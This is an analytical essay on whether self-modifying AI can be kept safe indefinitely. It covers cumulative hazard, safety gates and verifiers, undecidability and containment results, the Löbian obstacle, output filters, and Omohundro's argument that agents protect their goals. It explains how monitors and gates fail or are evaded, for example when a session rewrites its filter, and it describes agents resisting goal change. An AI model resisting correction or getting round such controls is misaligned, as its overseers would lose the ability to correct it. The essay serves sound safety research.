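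Copying an AI system doesn't protect against catastrophe the way copying a file protects against its loss, because the file is safe if any drive survives, while a single failing AI system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If 10,000 copies of a system each have an independent 0.001% chance per year of causing one, the hazard for the world is about 9.5% a year. Extra copies of a safeguard can lower the hazard, as long as they don't all fail for the same reason.

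Eubanks thinks something that can't rely on copies can survive only by getting better and better at predicting threats. If it can modify itself, those threats include its own future behaviour.

Developers can lower the hazard by learning from near misses, testing each version before release, and replacing old versions before they drift too far. Resetting an agent between runs also keeps drift from building up. The average hazard can also fall without any system improving. If half of all designs have a hazard of 2% a year and the other half 0.01%, the average starts at about 1%. After 200 years, nearly all the survivors belong to the safer half, and the survivors' average is about 0.045%. Trial and error works roughly this way for bridges, but it doesn't help if the first bad design to fail kills everyone.

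Drift pushes the hazard up, and so does growing capability, because a more capable system can do more damage when something goes wrong. We can treat the hazard as the chance of a serious fault multiplied by the share of such faults that end in catastrophe. If better testing makes faults rarer in proportion to $1/t^2$ while growing capability makes the catastrophic share rise in proportion to $t$, the hazard falls only as $1/t$, and its total is no longer finite if that goes on. (It can't go on for ever, since the share can't exceed 100%.)

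A hazard may also fall for a while and then stop falling. If safety work reduces it to 0.01% a year and no further, failure is eventually certain, and the chance that it has happened reaches 50% after roughly 6,900 years. Every real system probably has some minimum risk, if only from comet impacts. Nothing physical is therefore likely to stay safe forever, which is a reason to ask for a guarantee over a stated period instead.

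### The perpetual safety machine

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, the host asks how likely superintelligent AI is to destroy human civilisation within a hundred years. Yampolskiy replies by comparing a "perpetual safety machine" to a perpetual motion machine. He grants that developers may do well with the next few models, and later says that defenders can "definitely keep up for a while". But he thinks the gap in intelligence will eventually become too wide, and that defenders have to protect an infinite surface while an attacker needs only one weakness.

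This is a claim that the hazard won't fall fast enough, and may rise. It could well be true, but it doesn't settle how likely failure is within a hundred years. Fridman puts Yampolskiy's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone at 99.99% or more. To reach 99.99% within a century, the hazard would have to average about 9% a year. Perpetual safety could be impossible whether the hazard is 9% a year or a billionth of that.

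*Designing for perpetual control*, a forum post, opens with another version of the comparison, from 2024, in which Yampolskiy describes the goal as a device that will "always guarantee that the new iteration is just as safe". If each version is only as safe as the one before, the risk of failure stays constant, so the system will eventually fail unless its first version carried no risk at all. For a system that starts with some risk to have any chance of lasting forever, later versions have to be safer than earlier ones.

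Yampolskiy has held this view for some time, in plainer terms. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he says that we can at best hope for "Safer AI", never AI that is 100% safe, and that there is no partial safety where human existence is at stake. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) likewise predicts that there will be no permanent, fully safe option, and that temporary measures such as confining an AI will only delay the trouble.

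But a long enough delay is valuable. A system with a constant hazard of 1% a year has an even chance of causing a catastrophe within about 69 years, while one with a hazard of one in a million a year has the same chance within about 693,000 years. Neither system is 100% safe. Yampolskiy would need to show that no possible design can get the hazard down to one in a million a year. He quotes Yudkowsky's warning against claims about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute.

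### Why AI might differ from other lasting things

The same arithmetic applies to a state, a nuclear arsenal or the human species. If any of them has a yearly chance of ruin that never falls towards zero, ruin is certain in the end. Eubanks draws this conclusion about civilisations, and suggests that a democracy should keep working to reduce its chance of becoming a tyranny. The post *Designing for perpetual control* describes advanced AI as a "perpetual learning machine" that keeps modifying itself in response to the world. A commenter on the post objected that humanity seems to be one too, so "the same logic applies".

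I think this reply succeeds against any argument that relies only on small risks adding up. It leaves open whether something about AI keeps the hazard high, and several things might.

Yampolskiy argues that an AI catastrophe would allow no second chance, whereas someone whose account gets hacked can change the password. The same might be true of an all-out nuclear war or an engineered plague. Nobody can learn from a catastrophe that kills everyone, so people would have to lower the hazard by learning from smaller failures, and it is disputed whether these will come first. *Why They Disagree* compares Yampolskiy's reasoning with that of Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who considers such risks overstated. LeCun expects AI to develop gradually, with countermeasures following each breakthrough as they have before, and people's own AI assistants blocking manipulative AI much as spam filters block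 junk mail. *Why They Disagree* traces the dispute mainly to how fast capability will arrive and whether failures will be recoverable, so the two men disagree about how the hazard will change over time.

Self-modification is a better candidate. A bridge changes little in fifty years, so its record is good evidence about next year. The record of a system that rewrites itself is weaker evidence, because it is partly about versions that no longer exist. The risk may also depend on the number of changes rather than the number of years. If every change has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and the system makes 10,000 changes a day, the risk is about 1% a day, and the cumulative chance of catastrophe reaches about one half in 69 days.

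The post's author gave the commenter a different answer, which was that machines have different needs from ours. People who make their surroundings deadly to organic life die too, so they have a strong reason to stop. Self-sufficient machines might get steadily better at avoiding their own destruction while the hazard to people stayed the same. The commenter thought that long-lived machines might still protect everyone, because none of them could be sure of staying among the strong. The author replied that the machines would meet their own needs first, and that people would be dead by then. That answer is specific to AI, but it assumes the conflict of needs that substrate-needs convergence is meant to establish, so the argument from accumulating risk doesn't independently support substrate-needs convergence.

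### A gate for self-modifications

If each change carries a risk, the natural safeguard is to check the changes. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a preprint from March, Scrivens (2026) considers a system that keeps proposing changes to its own parameters and a gate that accepts or rejects each one. The gate has to use little computation, because a full safety check of every proposal would take too much.

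Scrivens describes the gate with two numbers. The false acceptance rate $\delta_n$ is the chance that it accepts the $n$th proposal if that proposal is unsafe. The true positive rate $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ is the chance that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. A good gate has to meet two conditions:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \mathrm{TPR}_n = \infty.$$

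The left-hand condition is finite total risk, and by the argument above it gives the gate some chance of never accepting an unsafe change. Scrivens at one point calls such a system "almost surely safe", which is too strong, because that chance could be only 5%. The right-hand condition requires the gate to keep accepting safe changes without limit, since otherwise a gate that rejected every change would pass.

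Suppose the gate is a classifier, meaning a rule that judges a proposal by certain measured features, and suppose that safe and unsafe proposals overlap in those features. Then the gate can't become stricter with unsafe proposals without also rejecting more safe ones. A standard inequality limits the trade:

$$\mathrm{TPR}_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\beta$ is less than one. Scrivens applies this to power-law schedules, in which $\delta_n$ falls at least as fast as $c/n^p$ for some $p$ greater than one. If $\delta_n$ is $1/n^2$ and $\beta$ is 2/3, the true positive rate is at most $C/n^{4/3}$, which also adds up to a finite total. So the gate accepts only a finite number of improvements and after that, in effect, rejects everything. If the overlap is mild enough for the inequality to hold with a suitable $\beta$, the same thing happens for every $p$ above one.

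Scrivens acknowledges an exception to this result. If the false acceptance rate falls more slowly, as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$, its total is still finite, and the best possible classifier may meet both conditions. The claim that no classifier can meet both is therefore true only for certain schedules. Scrivens considers the exception unimportant in practice, because the number of accepted improvements would still grow extremely slowly.

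A separate theorem limits how many safe changes a classifier can accept within a fixed total risk budget. The calculation assumes that the features of safe and unsafe proposals follow bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart. With a million steps and a budget of one, the best policy is to allow a false acceptance rate of one in a million at every step. Even if every proposal were safe, the best classifier would accept only about 87 of them. With ten thousand steps it would accept about 33, so a hundred times as many steps brings less than three times as many improvements. Scrivens compares the 87 with the roughly 500,000 that a gate relying on proof would accept.

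The figure of 87 depends heavily on how far apart the curves are. The same formula allows nearly 3,000 acceptances if they are two standard deviations apart, and about 226,000 if they are four apart. Scrivens has evidence that real separations are small. In three simulated robots they were between 0.06 and 0.09, which would allow fewer than two acceptances. But those separations come from random changes to small control networks, and they might be quite different for changes designed by an engineer or a capable AI.

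### How a verifier escapes, and at what price

A sound verifier accepts a change only if it has a proof that the result is safe, so its false acceptance rate is zero. Scrivens's example starts from a version of a robot controller that is known to be safe in a fixed list of scenarios. Let $m$ be the closest the robot comes to an obstacle in those scenarios, and let $L$ be a limit on how far its path can shift per unit of change in the controller's parameters. Then no change smaller than $r = m/L$ can cause a collision in those scenarios. The verifier accepts any version within distance $r$ of the original, a region Scrivens calls a ball. With $m = 0.326$ and $L = 44.57$, $r$ is about 0.0073.

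This gate meets both conditions, since it never accepts an unsafe version and can keep accepting safe ones forever. But all the versions it accepts lie within a tiny distance of the first. Scrivens's second condition counts accepted changes, not progress, so a system could meet it by repeatedly returning to the same versions. To move farther from the first version, the developer has to run the full safety check on a new version and draw a new ball around it.

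Classifiers and verifiers are also more alike than they sound. The ball check, like a classifier, accepts or rejects a version according to one measured feature, its distance from the safe version. The theorem does not apply to it because there are no unsafe versions within the accepted distance, so the overlap that the theorem assumes is missing. The check therefore relies on someone having proved that a region contains nothing unsafe. Finding such a region is much harder for a general agent than for a robot among a few obstacles, and there are limits on what anyone can prove about programs in general.

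*Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens's companion paper, shows how a small region limits the changes a gate can accept. In tests on a controller with 240 parameters, eighteen classifiers failed the two conditions. One that was trained only once had a false acceptance rate of 37%, and another that was repeatedly retrained eventually rejected everything. The ball gate accepted all 500 proposals with no errors, but these were about thirty times smaller than the changes in the main classifier tests. It would have accepted fewer than one in a million changes of the original size. The figure of 500,000 also assumes changes small enough for half of them to land inside the ball. Whatever the experiment, a classifier with a constant error rate above zero has to fail over unlimited steps, because its hazard is constant.

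When Scrivens chained one ball to the next, the results depended on the task. As a simulated robot arm improved, its safety margin grew from 2.88 to 5.61 over ten balls. With obstacles added, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 in a representative run, and the arm's controller almost stopped changing. One of the five runs with obstacles also produced six false acceptances in 400 checks. A correct value of $L$ would have ruled these out, but the chained runs used estimates. Scrivens has proven values for networks of up to 17,408 parameters, but the proven radius there is only 0.00003.

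Scrivens tested the method on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters, changing only 147,456 added parameters. He defined "safe" narrowly, as keeping perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, below twice its value after a short round of training. All 50 changed versions that Scrivens sampled inside the ball were safe in this sense, and the gate accepted about 35% of safe proposals. Scrivens calls the zero error rate conditional because $L$ was again an estimate, raised fivefold for caution.

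The test is weaker evidence for that estimate than it seems. Dividing the margin of 16.31 by the estimated $L$ of 0.168 gives a radius of about 97. Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, so the 50 samples came from a far smaller region than the estimate implies is safe. Outside the cap, 8 of 100 samples were unsafe, and if any of them lay closer than 97, the estimate was wrong. Without a valid $L$, the only evidence left is 50 successes out of 50, which can't rule out an error rate of 5%. A gate with that error rate would almost certainly fail over a million steps.

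The companion paper repeats the exercise on Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion parameters, over 200 training steps. The full safety check was ten adversarial prompts, and the model passed all 42 times the gate triggered the check. Scrivens then replaced it with a stricter check of 50 prompts, which the model failed 20 out of 49 times. The version at the end of training was not safe by the new standard. Scrivens says that the experiment tests the mechanism and not the quality of the safety check, which is fair. But the ball gate also misses any problem that its safety check misses.

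## What computability theory proves about certifying a system that changes itself

Scrivens's verifier never accepts an unsafe change because it requires a proof of safety first, and such proofs exist for a robot among a few obstacles. Computability theory, the study of which problems algorithms can solve, limits how far anyone can extend this method to programs in general. The theorems that set these limits are correct, and most have short proofs. But they restrict any particular machine far less than some writers suggest when they conclude that nobody could ever certify a self-modifying AI.

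### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program that counts upwards until it reaches a multiple of seven soon stops, but one that searches for an even number ending in 3 runs for ever. The halting problem is to find one algorithm that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program would stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such algorithm exists.

Suppose someone had a program $H$ that could always correctly determine whether a program would stop on a given input. They could then write a program $D$ that reads the code of any program and uses $H$ to check whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. $D$ then runs forever if $H$ outputs "stops", and stops if $H$ outputs "runs forever". When $D$ is given its own code, it does the opposite of what $H$ outputs, so $H$ is wrong about $D$.

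The proof shows that every candidate algorithm fails somewhere. $H$ might still be right about every program that anyone has ever wanted to run.

Deciding whether programs are safe is at least as hard as deciding whether they halt. Given any harmless program $P$, we can write a new program that runs $P$ and then does harm if $P$ finishes. The new program is safe exactly when $P$ never halts. An algorithm that could correctly classify every program as safe or unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

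Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of what a program does, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. The proof also runs $P$ first. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as its length or which instructions it contains, and designers can often use one of these to guarantee the behaviour they want. No algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever send an e-mail, but a program that can't change its code and has no instruction for sending e-mail won't send any.

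### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied the reduction to AI. They imagine a function, Harm, that takes a program and its input and decides whether running the program would harm people. A second function, Control, blocks the run if the answer is yes and allows it otherwise. Their test case runs an arbitrary Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) and then a routine that harms people. The Turing machine is cut off from the world, so the program harms people only if the machine halts. A correct version of Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so neither Harm nor Control, which depends on it, can exist.

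This proves the result only for arbitrary programs, as even Yampolskiy remarks. To extend it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any Turing machine, that its input is the state of the world, which may contain any program, and that it has at least one operation that harms humans. A single machine could then face as many situations as there are programs, and no algorithm could tell in every situation whether the machine would do harm.

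But the argument holds only if the machine is disposed, not just able, to run whatever program the world presents, and to do harm when that program ends. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, objects that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. A person with paper and a pencil can also carry out any program, but we hardly think of people as unpredictable in principle. The inference from undecidability to unpredictability still appears in recent work. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. CSER accepts that a system may well be unpredictable in practice because it is complicated, but that reason is separate from undecidability.

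Another problem is that the definition of containment requires a controller to block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A more cautious controller could allow a run only when it has a proof that the run is harmless. The theorem implies that this controller will sometimes block harmless runs, but not that it will ever allow a harmful one.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that even in the best case we would have to live with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". The effect on safety depends on the type of error. If the controller wrongly allows a fixed share of harmful runs, and such runs keep coming, it is certain to fail eventually, as with any constant hazard. Errors that are all false alarms make the system less useful but no less safe.

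They mention formal verification, in which people prove that a program meets a specification, and its use in train scheduling. They think it can't help here, because it works only for restricted kinds of program, while a superintelligence would have to deal with epidemics, poverty and climate change. That may be true of present methods, but it is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from the theorem. They also admit that everyone runs programs on their phones without proof of safety and is confident in them for practical purposes. They say computability theory can't settle whether the same confidence would be reasonable for a superintelligence.

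One of their own examples, the busy beaver, shows that particular cases of an undecidable problem can still be settled. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that leaves as many symbols on its tape as any machine with the same number of states can, and then stops. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers of every size. In 2021 the five-state case was still open, because about 40 machines seemed to run for ever but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that the record-holder from 1989, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, is a busy beaver, and a computer checked the proof line by line. The six-state case looks far harder. CSER's more familiar comparison is that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

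### Will safety survive the next change?

The programs in that argument do not change, but Gumbau Mezquita's preprint from June adds self-modification. His rule $\Phi$ turns the number of the current program into the number of the next. He assumes that this computation always finishes, and that what the next program does depends only on what the current one does, not on how its code is written.

Let $P$ now stand for a safety property. The theorem applies to rules under which at least one program with $P$ has a successor without it. It also assumes that a program that never produces output lacks $P$, and that its successor does too. For such a rule, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program and its successor both have $P$ or both lack it.

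Whether a program matches its successor on $P$, meaning both have it or both lack it, depends only on what the program does, because $\Phi$ depends only on that. The silent program matches its successor and the program that loses $P$ doesn't, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide this for every program.

Gumbau Mezquita then draws a corollary with two parts, neither of which follows from the theorem as he states it. The first is that no algorithm can determine whether a program will be safe after its next change, even if we already know that the current program is safe. The second is that lasting certification is possible only once the system's behaviour has stopped changing.

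His own example shows the gap in the first part. A program has $P$ if it gives an answer to every input. The rule turns each program into one that may answer the input 0 but runs for ever on every other input. No successor has $P$, even when the current program does, so an algorithm that always printed "no" would correctly report whether the next program has it. The theorem still holds for this rule, but only because no algorithm can decide in general whether the current program has $P$, which the corollary assumes is already known.

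The first part does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program counts as safe if it answers the input 0 with some number other than 13, and each update produces a program that answers $n$ as the old one answered $n+1$. Consider a program that answers 14 to the input 0, but on the input 1 runs some other program and answers 14 only if that program halts. It is safe before the update, but afterward it is safe exactly if the other program halts, which no algorithm can decide in every case.

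The second part fails for the same rule. If the system starts instead with the program that answers $n$ with $n+14$, then after $t$ updates it answers $n+14+t$. Its answer to the input 0 is then $14+t$, which is never 13. This line of algebra proves that the system always stays safe, even though its behaviour changes at every step. The theorem rules out an algorithm that would correctly grant or refuse lasting certificates for every possible starting program. It doesn't rule out lasting certificates for changing systems, because the rule in this example meets all the theorem's conditions and the system can still be certified.

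Gumbau Mezquita himself concedes that designers can escape the theorem by restricting $\Phi$ to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, though this somewhat limits self-improvement. He also says that his results don't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe, and that whether a particular system ever goes wrong is an empirical question that can't be settled in advance by a general theorem.

### Tests and supervisors

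Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a system can pass a verifier's tests at every stage without ever being safe, if each test covers only a finite set of inputs. He constructs a sequence of programs, each of which answers correctly on the inputs the verifier will check at that stage and wrongly on all others.

This is a good reason not to treat a perfect test record as proof. But the construction needs to know the test inputs in advance. A tester who chose inputs at random from a much larger set, after the program was fixed, would almost certainly catch a program that was wrong on nearly everything. (A program that was wrong on one input in a billion would probably still pass.)

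He extends the point to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that it can inspect only a finite part of the system's behaviour. That is true of verifiers that only watch a program run. A verifier can also analyse the code, which is how the algebra above covered infinitely many versions without running any of them.

A simpler practical risk is that a system may start using a new version of itself before the check on that version has finished. Developers can remove this risk by making the system wait, though a slow check could leave it idle for a long time.

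If no simple checker is good enough, a developer might use a second AI to supervise the first, and a third to supervise the second. Gumbau Mezquita argues that however many supervisors are added, the last one remains uncertified. He reasons that a supervisor weaker than the system it checks will miss something, while one that is strong enough must also be a general, self-modifying AI, so its future reliability is just as undecidable. His argument is directed at scalable oversight, a family of methods in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, for instance by arguing against each other in front of a judge.

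The regress arises only if every supervisor keeps modifying itself. The theorem assumes this, but a powerful supervisor doesn't have to modify itself, since a program that never changes can still carry out any computation. A supervisor also doesn't have to be as clever as the system it supervises. It can require a proof and check that each line follows from the ones before. A small program that people can read for themselves can do this, even though finding the proof might take extraordinary ability.

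Gumbau Mezquita discusses this method, known as proof-carrying code, and objects that the AI could not take safe actions whose proofs are too long. That is true, but it again makes the AI less useful rather than less safe. His regress argument is stronger against supervisors that keep learning while they supervise and judge by observation.

### Traffic lights that are safe for ever

No algorithm decides every case, but it doesn't follow that nobody can prove any persistent system safe. Traffic lights are a counterexample. At a crossing of two roads, a controller starts with both lights red and makes one change at a time, according to two rules:

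- A light may turn from red to green only if the other light is red.
- A green light may turn amber, and an amber light may turn red, at any time.

The invariant is that at least one light is red. It holds at the start. If a light turns green, the other is red by the first rule. If a light turns amber, it was green before, so the other was red and still is. If a light turns red, at least one light is red. Every permitted change preserves the invariant, so it holds after any number of changes, with no time limit and no probabilities involved.

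This controller doesn't learn, but we can add a second program that does. The second program analyzes traffic data and rewrites itself every night, and it can be as complicated as we like. It can only request light changes, and the controller rejects any request that breaks the rules. It may be impossible to tell whether the second program will one day get stuck. If it does, the lights stay as they are and drivers have to wait, but the two roads never have green at the same time. The whole system persists, modifies part of itself without limit and provably keeps its safety property.

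The proof does not guarantee that the system is safe. According to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), such results generally show that a system's behaviour meets certain requirements if its environment meets certain assumptions. The environment may not meet those assumptions, and behaviour that meets the requirements may still be unsafe.

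At the crossing, the assumptions include working bulbs and drivers who stop at red. A relay can weld shut and leave a green light on after the controller has switched it off. The requirement may also be wrong. Lights that are always red satisfy the invariant, and so do lights that turn amber for only a tenth of a second, which would cause crashes. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can do very well by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. They point out that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code, and that nobody can verify the specification itself, because there is no separate formal definition of what people want.

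Third, the proof doesn't cover later changes to the controller. It no longer applies if a technician installs new software or the learning program finds a way to write to the controller's memory.

People have proved things about much bigger programs than this. Russell and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification. They think engineers could build AI on top of verified parts like it. But an AI system acts in an environment that its designer only partly knows, unlike ordinary software, which runs on a machine whose workings the designer knows. It may be possible to prove that the system acts correctly given what it knows, which is weaker than proving that it acts safely.

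The counterexample refutes the claim that nobody can prove any persistent or self-modifying system safe, but it doesn't show how to prove a general AI safe. The traffic lights are easy to prove safe because every dangerous change must pass through one small controller, and because "both green" precisely describes the danger. Nobody has found a comparable bottleneck for everything a general agent might do to the world, or a formula that picks out the actions that would kill people. Ellen's doubts about control are largely doubts that such a bottleneck could exist, and computability theory doesn't settle whether one could.

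### Accepting only successors that come with a proof

A self-modifying agent might accept a successor only if it can prove that the successor is safe. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to this rule in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The reference page *Tiling Agents* defines an agent that "tiles" as one that creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn.

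The obstacle comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Let $T$ be a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write $\Box p$ for "$T$ proves $p$". The theorem is

$$\Box(\Box p \to p) \to \Box p.$$

In words, if $T$ proves the statement "if $T$ proves $p$, then $p$ is true", then $T$ also proves $p$. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If $T$ could prove the seemingly harmless statement "if $T$ proves the Riemann hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", it would also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

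Now suppose that Agent 1 takes an action only if it finds a proof in $T$ that the action is safe. It considers switching on Agent 2, which follows the same rule with the same theory but thinks faster, so Agent 1 can't list in advance what Agent 2 will do. The reasoning it needs goes like this:

1. Agent 2 will take an action $b$ only if $T$ proves that $b$ is safe.
2. If $T$ proves that $b$ is safe, then $b$ is safe.
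3. So whatever Agent 2 does will be safe.

Agent 1 can establish the first line by reading Agent 2's code. By Löb's theorem, it can prove the second line for a given $b$ only if it can already prove that $b$ is safe. Agent 1 would therefore have to approve every action Agent 2 might take beforehand, which defeats the purpose of building a faster successor.

This happens even if Agent 2 is no cleverer. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) observes that an agent of this kind can't affirm that even its present reasoning is sound, so it couldn't approve an exact copy of itself. It could approve a successor that used a weaker theory, because a strong theory can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor would need a still weaker theory for its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Limiting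 the length of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* establishes a version of Löb's theorem for such proofs.

This is an obstacle to self-trust, but it doesn't make the successors dangerous. If people switched on the whole line of agents themselves, and $T$ is sound, then every action by every agent would have a correct proof behind it and would be safe. People already trust theories like $T$ from the outside whenever they rely on a mathematical proof. This solution requires the theory and the checker to stay fixed, so the agents can improve everything except the standard they have to meet. One commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a forum post about tiling research, would be content with such a "fixed meta level", as long as the AI underneath it could still become very powerful.

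Other remedies change the agent:

- *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests forbidding the successor to act. It then serves as a theorem-proving assistant, and the first agent decides what to do with each result. This is much easier to justify, but the first agent still has to do all the acting.
- *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that trust particular beliefs for which they have good reasons, but have no general confidence in their own beliefs. Löb's theorem can't be derived in the resulting logic. It is less clear how such an agent could approve a successor wholesale, since wholesale approval seems to need the general confidence that it has given up.
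- Agents can reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to them, but he didn't show that they would in fact preserve their properties.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later developed "reflective oracles", with which a probabilistic agent can have consistent beliefs about agents like itself. *Seeking Collaborators* explains that this doesn't solve the problem in practice, because it relies on computations that can predict the output of any computation, including their own, and no feasible computer seems able to do that.

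*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic positive results for agents that choose the action with the highest expected value, assuming the agent correctly predicts which action its later self will find best. An informal 2026 note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes this assumption and finds that a small prediction error adds to the final result but doesn't compound. The agent may still have some reason to change itself unless the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, which the note doesn't show.

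Today's self-improving systems don't follow the proof rule. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, discusses coding agents that edit their own code and favour the versions that score best on programming benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found that a version's score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Löb's theorem doesn't limit these agents, because they never try to prove anything about their successors, but they also have no guarantee to pass on.

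### Systems that are guaranteed to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can check every possible AI system for alignment, so they propose building systems that are aligned by construction. The designer starts with a finite set of components and operations proven to have the desired property, and combines them only in ways that preserve it. This restriction still leaves infinitely many systems to choose from.

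Another proposed requirement is that every system must halt. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input and then stops. If the input is $L$ bits long, there are $2^L$ possible inputs, and in principle somebody could run the network on all of them and look at the results. For an input of 1,000 bits, the length of a short sentence, that would take about $10^{301}$ runs.

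Because nobody could do this, Melo and colleagues suggest a filter. A separate program, the judge, checks each output before anyone receives it. If an output fails the check, the system returns a harmless substitute. Every output people receive then passes the check, whatever the network does internally, and nobody has to predict what the network will do.

Agents complicate this because they call the language model in a loop, which may never end even though each call does. In some reasoning models, a mechanism even adds the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop, so that it thinks for longer. If the system never finishes, the judge has no final output to examine. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. (Aran Nayebi's results on shutdown also rely on a finite horizon.) Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the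 agent a utility $U = R(s) - C(t)$, in which the time penalty $C(t)$ eventually outweighs any reward $R(s)$.

Their claim that this utility guarantees halting is too strong. It gives the agent a motive to stop, which works only if the agent actually maximises $U$ and stopping ends the penalty. A counter that the agent can't reach, by contrast, doesn't depend on the agent's motives.

Safety is undecidable even for programs that always halt. Suppose a program takes a number $n$, runs some other program for $n$ steps, and does harm only if the other program has finished by then. It always halts, but deciding whether any input makes it do harm means deciding whether the other program ever halts, which is the halting problem. For safety to be decidable, the inputs must also be limited in size, as they are in the neural-network example.

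Safety doesn't require halting either, since the traffic lights never halt. Melo and colleagues state that halting makes it possible to check whether a system is aligned but doesn't make it aligned, and that a designer could use the same construction to build a provably misaligned system.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting AI to finite, halting machines still leaves verification difficult. Checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle but can take far too long to be practical. Chess, for example, is finite, but its roughly $10^{44}$ positions are too many to work through. A system that modifies itself may also change its configuration, so he thinks a useful certificate would have to cover all finite configurations. Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950) shows that no algorithm can even list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure, let alone decide which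 ones are. He concludes that no verifier can always be right, answer every case and run reasonably fast all at once.

The time required is a strong objection to exhaustive checking, which Melo and colleagues themselves call intractable. Trakhtenbrot's theorem is a less serious obstacle to certification, because it concerns methods that must work for every statement, and particular statements about all finite configurations can still have easy proofs. For example, if a traffic light may turn green only when all the others at the junction are red, then at most one road ever has a light that isn't red, however many roads the junction has. The verifier's trilemma doesn't rule out certification either, because a verifier that is always right and reasonably fast can refuse to certify the cases it can't decide.

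The filter avoids both problems and also works for a system that persists. Suppose an agent works in daily sessions that each halt and leave notes for the next. If the filter blocks harmful outputs whatever the notes contain, every session is safe, and so is an endless series of them. This is an invariant like the one at the crossing, and it fails in the same way if a session can rewrite the filter.

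Melo and colleagues assume that the judge already captures human values and can evaluate any output, and they call defining it the main practical difficulty. The judge also examines outputs one at a time, so it could approve two orders for chemicals that are harmless separately but deadly together, unless it kept track of earlier orders. And a harmless substitute isn't always available. A chatbot can decline to answer, but an autopilot that sends no command during a landing may crash the aircraft.

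## Whether a system could keep its goals unchanged for a very long time

Landry and Ellen expect self-sufficient machinery to lose its original goals eventually, because new variants keep appearing and no control can stop them all. The opposing argument is that an agent that plans ahead has a motive to keep its goals, and that computers can preserve information far more exactly than genes or traditions can.

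### Why an agent would protect its goals

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argues that an agent would have a motive to keep its goals. He imagines an agent that loves books. A mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, might give it the goal of burning them. If the agent foresees this, it will judge the change by its current goal, and a future spent burning books will seem about as bad as a future can be. So it will try to prevent the change.

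Let $U$ be the agent's present utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number according to how desirable it is, and let $V$ be some other utility function. Normally

$$E[U \mid \text{keep } U] \ge E[U \mid \text{switch to } V],$$

where $E$ stands for the expected value. A later self that aims at $U$ should achieve at least as much of it as an equally capable later self that aims at something else.

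The argument works only if the agent has a definite goal. Omohundro thinks self-improving systems will acquire one, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles for ever without ending up anywhere better. A system that examines its own design would remove such loops, write its goal down explicitly and protect it.

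He allows three exceptions. A goal might refer to the stored utility function itself, for example by rewarding the agent for setting it to zero. The function might take up so much memory that the agent deletes parts it never expects to use. And an agent might openly adopt a taste for revenge to deter its rivals, even if taking revenge would set back its other goals. The paper behind the talk, Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), also describes these drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so a designer might be able to counteract them.

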